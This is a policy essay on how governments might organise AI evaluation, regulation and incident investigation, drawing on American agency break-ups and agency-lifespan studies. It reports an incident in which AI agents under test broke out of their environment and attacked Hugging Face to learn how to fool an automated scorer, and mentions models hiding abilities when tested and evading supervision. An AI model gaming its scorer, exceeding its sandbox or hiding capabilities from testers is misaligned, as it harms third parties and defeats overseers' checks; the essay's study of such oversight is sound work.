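On these criteria, the best arrangement is probably to give a regulator an emergency power to delay a release for a few weeks after the evaluation body reports a serious finding. The regulator would have to give public reasons for any extension. People who think a veto would mainly delay useful products, or hand the market to foreign competitors, would still object.

### Investigating incidents

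Incident investigation requires current technical knowledge and the power to compel evidence, but no other coercive powers. The investigator should be separate from the regulator, whose rules may have contributed to the incident, and from the evaluation body, whose tests may have missed the danger or caused the harm.

| Function | Knowledge changes | Coercion | Conflicts of value | Secrecy | Suitable body |
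|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing test methods | Within months | No | Few | Some | Evaluation body |
| Testing models | Within months | If a developer refuses | Few | High | Evaluation body: public for classified tests, public or private for others |
| Setting standards for tests | Within months | Little | Some | Some | **Contested:** evaluation body, or a separate standards body |
| Setting limits on danger | Over years | Yes | Many | Low | **Contested:** regulator, legislature or industry body |
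| Demanding information | Slowly | Yes | Some | High | Regulator |
| Permitting or stopping release | Within months | Yes | Many | Some | **Contested:** regulator, minister, industry body or nobody |
| Investigating incidents | Within months | For evidence | Few | High at first | Separate investigator |
| Imposing sanctions | Slowly | Yes | Some | Low | Regulator and courts |
| Advising government | Within months | No | Some | High | Public evaluation body |

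### Three American break-ups

The United States has several times divided an agency whose functions conflicted.

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Around 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up of a reactor with a broken pipe, and most of the water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The commission was already licensing plants that relied on this kind of cooling. It held more than a year of hearings, at which some of its own experts disputed its proposed rules.

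Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over energy research and weapons. Congress also gave the NRC a research office so the regulator could check safety claims itself.

The split only partly worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, and that the agency was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety enough attention. A valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, where a similar valve stuck open. After the accident, the NRC created an office to analyse data from working reactors.

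The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. When it began work in 1967, it depended on the Department of Transportation for administrative support, although its investigations could implicate that department's regulators. Congress made it fully independent from 1975.

In 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door. The FAA relied on an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974, another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The investigators had already identified the problem, so independence alone would not have saved the second aircraft. The 1974 act that made the NTSB independent also required the transport secretary to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

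The NTSB still cannot write rules or fine anyone. It says that recipients adopt more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, although a board could raise that figure by recommending only what it expects recipients to accept. In a 1999 study commissioned by the NTSB, RAND found that the board's staff were overworked and questioned the board's reliance on technical experts from companies that might later face lawsuits over the same accident. An AI investigator would probably have to rely on such experts too, because few people outside a developer understand its systems.

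The NTSB is also an imperfect precedent for a body that tests AI models before release. A plane crash creates public pressure to act on the investigators' advice, whereas a bad test result may be known to only a few people.

Offshore drilling is the least encouraging case. The Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in April 2010, the Interior Department split the agency into separate bodies for revenue collection, leasing and safety enforcement.

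A national commission on the disaster blamed both the agency's interest in revenue and its shortage of money and technical skill. An Interior Department review in 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Separating the functions did not by itself provide more trained inspectors. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

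The cases suggest that separation helps most when a body would otherwise have to criticise itself or its own department, and that it does little for a body that lacks skilled staff. This evidence is limited because nobody can know how the undivided agencies would have performed, and Congress made other reforms at the same time. For AI, the cases imply that separating testing from industry promotion is more important than separating it from regulation.

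### Links between evaluator and regulator

Whenever a government divides the functions, information has to cross between institutions. Five links would help.

**A duty to notify** would require an evaluator to tell the regulator about a serious finding within, say, 24 hours. The AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, as ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) explains. A duty on the evaluator would cover dangers found in testing before any incident. But it might make developers less open with the evaluator, so it should apply only above a level of danger known to everyone in advance.

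**A right to commission a test** lets a regulator follow up a finding without employing a full testing team. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can make a firm obtain and pay for an independent expert's report. In AI, the regulator should choose the expert, because few experts have no ties to the developers.

A deadline for a public response prevents a regulator from ignoring a warning. The 90 days allowed for responding to NTSB recommendations would be too long for AI, because a developer may release another model in that time. A regulator could respond privately within ten days and publicly within thirty. The public response could describe the type of danger and the action taken, without explaining how to carry out an attack.

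**Legal permission to share secrets** matters because an evaluator may otherwise be unable to report a finding lawfully. In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and a private evaluator's contract may allow it to tell only its client. A statute could name the bodies that may receive a finding and require them to protect it.

**Staff exchange** passes on knowledge that written reports leave out, such as how confident the testers were. It can also become a way for one institution to control another. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, former officials had described a request that CAISSI staff report informally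 to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) noted concerns about the centre's independence. Fixed-term secondments, in which staff keep answering to their home institution, would reduce this risk.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how existing institutions divided the work when there were few such links.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI,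 as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

Private investigators did most of the technical work. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers and published its findings on 29 July. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026).

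For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and identified about 700 agents that had joined the attack. They found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many news reports had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but locking the answers away would not have removed the motive for the attack.

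But OpenAI had set the terms. It asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, excluded its own response from the review and could redact material that was not public. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The limit on dates was more serious because, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

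One possible sign appeared on a German wiki for software developers, which thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used as a noticeboard from 11 May to 2 July. Four outside researchers later attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, ABC Color reported. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the case, but a Commission spokesman would not say when it arrived.

Regulators mostly asked whether OpenAI had broken the law. The company had notified the European Commission of the intrusion before announcing it, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The dispute over whether the AI Act applies complicated the Commission's later requests for information. Hardwareluxx explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.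 Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested instead treating the intrusion as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* called this the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, also sought information from OpenAI.

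California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He then served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity. On 16 November he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

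Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He has called the intrusion one of 80 known incidents. The penalties would total $200,000 if a court counted each incident as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents in the attack. Either sum is small for OpenAI, so the order matters more. To write it, a judge would have to decide what makes a test environment secure, and courts are poorly equipped to set such standards.

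California also has a financial interest in the industry. AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This conflict of interest resembles the one at the old drilling regulator, but reorganising an agency could not remove it, because the whole state government benefits from the money. It did not prevent the state from suing OpenAI.

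**Legislators** asked questions and proposed laws. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions with a deadline of 1 October. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models (AP, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He would not have needed to ask if OpenAI had been legally required to share that information.

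Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" that could rapidly shut down their models. Representative Jay Obernolte argued for giving the federal testing centre more resources. The centre was in a weak position to help because it had no permanent head, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports, according to El Comercio. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force will review how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

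Nobody performed a full independent investigation of the root causes. METR's researchers had the technical skill, but their remit was narrow and they had only the evidence OpenAI chose to provide. California and the Federal Trade Commission could demand evidence, but their task was to enforce the law, and a settlement could end a lawsuit before the technical causes became public.

METR called for investigations of this kind after the incident. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour. A narrower early investigation could establish the basic facts quickly. A more thorough one would retrain models without parts of the training data to see what had caused the behaviour.

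A permanent investigator modelled on the NTSB could do this work. American law bars the use of the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. Under the same rule for AI, plaintiffs and prosecutors would have to gather their own evidence, but the investigator would be able to explain the causes of an incident without proving anyone liable.

### A dangerous result on day 10

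Suppose a developer submits a new model for a 30-day review, the period Hassabis proposed. On day 10, the model breaks into a simulated water company's control system in 4 of 10 attempts. Each set of ten attempts takes three days.

A second team repeats the test on days 11 to 13. If the model's true success rate is 40 per cent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is less than 1 per cent, so the team can quickly check whether the first result was a fluke. The developer then spends days 14 to 20 adding safeguards.

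Checking the repair takes longer. If the safeguards cut the success rate to 10 per cent, another ten attempts would have a 35 per cent chance of showing no successes, and the model would wrongly look safe. The testers need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. That takes about nine days, from day 21 to day 29, and leaves one day for a decision.

**A specialist without a veto.** The evaluator tells the developer and ministers on day 10. Ministers can urge the developer to wait. If the evaluator's access agreement allows it, they can also warn water companies, which would then have up to 20 days to prepare. On day 30 the developer may release the model anyway, perhaps because it thinks few attackers would bother to try ten times. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would also have to publish the findings and its response.

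**A regulator with legal powers.** In the EU, the AI Office would first need early access to the model and a resolution to the dispute over whether the AI Act applies before release. Even if it had both and the Commission issued preliminary findings on day 10, the developer would have until at least day 31 to answer them, a day after the planned launch. The urgent procedure is faster, but a dangerous test result alone would not justify using it.

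The Commission could still restrict or withdraw the model after release. The developer might wait to avoid this, but a recall would achieve little if people had already downloaded the model's weights. Under approval regulation, the developer would need permission to launch on day 30. The regulator could take more time to check the repair, but other developers would then wait longer for their own reviews.

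**A private evaluator under public supervision.** A licensed verifier would report its findings to its client, the developer, on day 10. Unless the law required the verifier to notify its supervisor, nobody else might know. With 20 days left, the developer could hire a more lenient verifier, which might run only ten attempts and report that the model usually failed, even if the model's true success rate was 40 per cent.

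With Hassabis's single standards body, the developer could not hire another evaluator, but it could still launch on day 30 while reviews were voluntary. Once reviews became compulsory, the dispute would be about whether 2 successes in 29 attempts count as a pass. The developer's rivals would fund the body that decided this, and might gain from the delay.

Some of the links would help under any of these designs. If the evaluator had to notify the regulator within a day, the regulator could commission the repeat test itself and share a warning with water companies by day 14. But if the tester had found the same ability on day 20, the repeat test and the repair would have left no time in the review to check whether the repair worked. A serious finding should therefore extend the review until someone has checked the repair. Someone would need at least a short-term veto to make a developer wait.

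## Whether evaluators need legal power to see the models

A 30-day review can start only when the developer hands over the model. The European Commission can demand access, but AISI relies on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that changing this would take legislation.

Defenders of voluntary access think a willing developer will show testers more, and sooner, than a law could make a reluctant one show. Critics reply that testers who can lose their access at any moment depend on the companies they test.

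OpenAI's work in 2025 with two government testers, America's CAISI and Britain's AISI, is good evidence for the defenders of voluntary access. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI also gave AISI prototypes, internal policy documents and versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and the two teams met every week. A court order could have produced the documents, but probably not the weekly meetings. However, the account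 is OpenAI's own, and companies rarely publicise collaborations that go badly.

### What each level of access can show

If a tester asks a model to plan an attack on a hospital's network and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the skill. It may also have refused, or recognised the test and held back, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. Deeper access helps the tester tell these explanations apart.

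*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives testers full access to its internal workings.

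Testers who can only query the finished product learn much more from a success than from a failure. If the model produces a working attack, it has the ability and its safeguards failed. A failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards blocked it. Testing a version trained without refusals, with the filters switched off, removes most of this doubt but makes the test more dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners, and noted that some cyber tests deliberately lower the safeguards.

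Reading the model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering, helps reduce the remaining doubt. Testers may find that the model worked out the attack but withheld it, or that it remarked on being tested. But the written reasoning may leave out what drove the answer, so a harmless-looking record is weaker evidence than an incriminating one. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access because the testers see only text.

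Grey-box access can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can only repeat the question needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester with the probabilities can calculate directly how likely the answer is. This works only for answers the tester can write down in advance, so it is less useful for a long cyberattack that could succeed in many ways.

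Testers can also train the model further on examples of the dangerous task. If it still fails, they can be more confident that it lacks the ability, and that a criminal who retrained it would not get much better results. This test matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because any user with enough skill can retrain them.

White-box access lets testers look inside the model for patterns linked to dishonesty, or change its internal state to bring out behaviour that no prompt reveals. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that would benefit from such access, argues that without it outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under human control.

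All these levels of access can still leave out models that a company uses internally and never releases. A tester who sees only the next product cannot tell whether a more capable model is evading supervision inside the company. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Developers have sometimes agreed to give evaluators access to such models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

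Even with access, testers are limited by time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a long review, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

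Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might recover its weights. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers or having testers work on its premises. It can also grant deeper access only when more is at stake. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

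### What evaluators said in 2024

When AISI was about six months old, researchers at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute asked evaluators how well voluntary access was working. *Safety first?*, which the institute published in May 2024, drew on conversations with dozens of experts. Interviewees for the full study came from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups, according to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

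Even testers with access could usually only send prompts to a model, not inspect its training data. Small changes after a test could undo a model's safety features, so a company could show AISI one version and sell another. Many interviewees thought testing practices served companies better than the public or regulators. The institute also cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access to their latest models that it had requested. The institute called for legal powers to obtain models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases.

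AISI's position has improved a lot since then. By 2025 it was testing versions of models with safeguards removed, and before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed more than a dozen flaws AISI had found. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models, and quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's later description of its work as "world-leading".

Changes between model versions still make evaluation difficult. In April 2026, AISI used its early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

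### The interruption of autumn 2026

In September 2026, AISI's access came under pressure from the American government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to a set of American organisations (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

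That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had said that nobody outside the United States had it. De Zoete added that AISI could still test some of the world's most capable models before release, and had done so with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with that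 policy only if American agencies had already reviewed the model or the policy was less firm than the official suggested.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). In public, the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon. In a speech covered by NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he spoke of working with the Americans "to retain access", without conceding that any had been lost. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything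 beyond Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Neither date shows when the White House made its request or when AISI next received a model. For Mythos 5.1, the gap in access began at launch, 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and Narayan did not list every model AISI was then testing.

The episode supports the critics of voluntary access, but it does not show that developers are unreliable when left alone, because another government intervened. Diplomacy apparently ended the dispute. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

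### Evaluators inside the companies

That autumn, developers also offered some private evaluators much deeper access. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea and promised "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

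The companies then negotiated over what this meant. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

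Anthropic announced its first detailed terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

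Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Faculty, directly. Faculty's owner, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

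Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair for daily access, but banks have to admit their inspectors and cannot choose them.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests and cannot publish results about models used only internally, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

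Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

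Limited access can still produce useful findings. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Even so, few people would call Apollo's terms employee-like. Employees may also hesitate to help outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with such evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

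### What a legal power would add

A legal right of access would help most when a developer does not want to cooperate. AISI could have used one to require models from the companies that reportedly withheld them in 2024. It could also have guaranteed a test of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, if the law had required access to the finished version and enough time to examine it. A statute could also cover internal models and protect employees who speak to evaluators. Companies that cooperate would no longer risk losing time to a rival that refuses.

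But a law cannot make engineers helpful. A developer could comply by handing over the model with thousands of pages of documents and answering only written questions. Testers with full access to a model they barely understand may learn less in 20 days than testers who have narrower access but can call an engineer. The European Commission can demand technical access to a model, but METR has office space at Anthropic as well as access, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's evaluators as they would with colleagues. The Commission has apparently not yet compelled a test, so nobody knows how much a developer would still cooperate if it did.

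A British power would also be weak against companies based abroad. A developer that disliked the terms could withhold its model from Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people, and release it everywhere else. Leaving the EU's larger market would cost a developer more. Criminals abroad could still use a model withheld from Britain to attack British hospitals, and AISI would know less about it than before.

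A British statute would have helped least in the dispute that interrupted AISI's access. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to disobey either the British or the American government, and they would probably have disobeyed the British one. Earlier in the year, the United States had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

Britain would still gain from a reserve power to compel access when a developer refuses it, with voluntary agreements remaining the normal route. A regulator should hold this power rather than AISI. Ministers would need to settle the American problem separately. They could accept that American agencies see each new model first, in return for a fixed limit on their review, say ten days, after which the developer may give the model to AISI.

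## How long an evaluation body should last

A legal right to examine models is of little use if the testers have left by the time a developer refuses access. Britain's evaluators have worked under four names since April 2023, and the American centre has had three since November 2023. Both governments kept their testing teams, but neither team could tell recruits or developers what it would look like in two years.

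### The case for a temporary body

AI changes faster than legislation. In 2023 evaluators relied heavily on asking a model questions and scoring its answers. By 2026 they were testing agents that sometimes attacked real companies during the test. If a legislature had written the 2023 methods into an evaluation body's duties, it would have had to amend the law or pay for tests that were no longer very informative. If an evaluation body closes after three years, the government can design its successor to address the dangers present at that time.

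A closing date also forces somebody to ask whether the work is still worth doing. If nobody asks, a temporary body can become permanent. The United States created the Federal Energy Administration during the Arab oil embargo of late 1973, expecting it to regulate oil and gas for a couple of years. Its purpose then widened to energy independence, a goal with no obvious end. Washington Monthly said the agency should have been a militia but had become "a standing army". Congress merged it into the new Department of Energy in 1977.

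Short appointments might attract researchers who would never become career officials but would give up an industry salary for a year to work on an urgent problem. This is the other attraction of a temporary body, but a permanent body can offer short appointments too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dates from 1958, and its programme managers usually stay for only three to five years.

### The case for a permanent body

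Testers get better with practice, and a short-lived body gives them little time to practice. Suppose a two-year body needs six months to hire people and set up secure computers, and its staff start leaving six months before it closes. It works at full strength for one of its two years, while a ten-year body with the same delays does so for nine of its ten. A longer-lived body can also compare models over time, as AISI did when it found that open models were catching up with closed ones.

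Developers can wait for a temporary body to close. A company that expects a bad result and knows the evaluator has six months left can spend those months negotiating over confidentiality. It has much less reason to stall if the same evaluators will be back next year to test its next model.

A long life can also make it easier for a body to report unwelcome findings. Staff who will soon need a minister to renew their organisation have a reason to soften a report that would embarrass the minister. A body with no closing date can still face this pressure, because a minister may be able to close it at any time. AISI has no closing date, but it also has no statutory protection.

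### How often agencies die

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) tested the common claim that government agencies never die. He compared the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 organisations, about 15 per cent, had disappeared.

Two snapshots fifty years apart make agencies look longer-lived than they are, because an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither. Kaufman's study also left out agencies outside the executive departments. To avoid both problems, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) uses the federal government's official manual to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59 per cent, not the 62 per cent given in the paper. Dividing those 251 endings by the total number of years the agencies existed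 gives a rate of nearly 4 per cent a year, compared with about 0.3 per cent for Kaufman's 1923 group.

Many of the closures had political causes. An agency's risk of closure in a given year was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action.

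Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, then asked whether political insulation lengthens an agency's life. Insulation here means legal features that limit the president's influence over an agency. Converting the coefficients of his main statistical model into multiples of an agency's typical lifespan gives these estimates, with other factors held constant:

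| Feature | What it does | Typical lifespan multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | Makes it harder for a president to close or redesign the agency alone | 1.6 |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | Weakens the president's control over the agency's budget request | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Limits dismissals | 1.5 |
| Party-balance rules | Limits how many leaders can come from one party | 3.2 |
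| Temporary by design | Ties the agency to one limited task | 0.2 |

The estimate for fixed terms is the least reliable of these. Exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies appears to lengthen an agency's life almost twelvefold, but only one exempt agency in the data ever ended, so that estimate means little.

Insulation makes some agencies harder to close, but Lewis thinks it also makes Congress less keen to close them. Congress's political centre moves slowly, while a new president can change an agency's direction abruptly, so an agency that the president cannot easily redirect tends to stay closer to what Congress wants. Agencies with fixed terms and party-balance rules last longer even though these features don't make closure legally harder, which fits this explanation. However, Lewis had no direct measure of what agencies did, and agencies that received insulation may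 have had stronger supporters to begin with. He also does not regard long life as good in itself, and worries that presidents will inherit a bureaucracy they cannot manage.

These studies apply only roughly to AI evaluators. They exclude research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the official manual. Survival as they measure it is also a weak standard for an evaluator, because they do not count a renaming or transfer alone as a death. A body can pass Lewis's test of survival after losing its director, its priorities and its name.

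A statute also offers weaker protection in Britain than in the United States, because a new majority in a parliamentary system can usually repeal its predecessor's laws. Lewis cites the political scientists Moe and Caldwell, who argue that politicians in such systems protect a policy by other means, such as organising those who benefit from it. For AISI, those might be the hospitals and banks that rely on its warnings.

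Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that an American agency's risk of closure peaks about five years after it starts work. The American testing centre will reach that age in November 2028, the month of a presidential election.

### Sunset clauses and gentler tools

A sunset clause ends a body or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first American sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982 (McMurtry, *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 2002). In Texas, renewal typically lasts 12 years (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, *What does “Sunset” mean?*).

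Sunset reviews abolish few of the bodies they examine. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977, which led to the outright abolition of 42 agencies and programmes, or 7 per hundred reviews. Another 54 stopped operating as separate bodies, but their work moved elsewhere. In 2025, for example, legislators declined to renew the Texas Lottery Commission and gave the lottery to the state's licensing department. US states ended about 13 per cent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, according to *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, and most of those that Texas closed were minor.

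Reviews also cost money. In a survey cited by the Center for Effective Government, 16 of the 32 states that had adopted sunset processes had since dropped them. South Carolina did so in 1998 after finding that its reviews cost much more than the closures saved.

A review can improve a body without closing it. Waller, in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, finds that states with sunset programmes spend less while providing more services, apparently because legislators watch agencies more closely, not because they close obsolete ones. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarises a 2025 study by Jones and Quandt, adds that the threat of expiry must be credible, which it is not if legislators renew everything out of habit.

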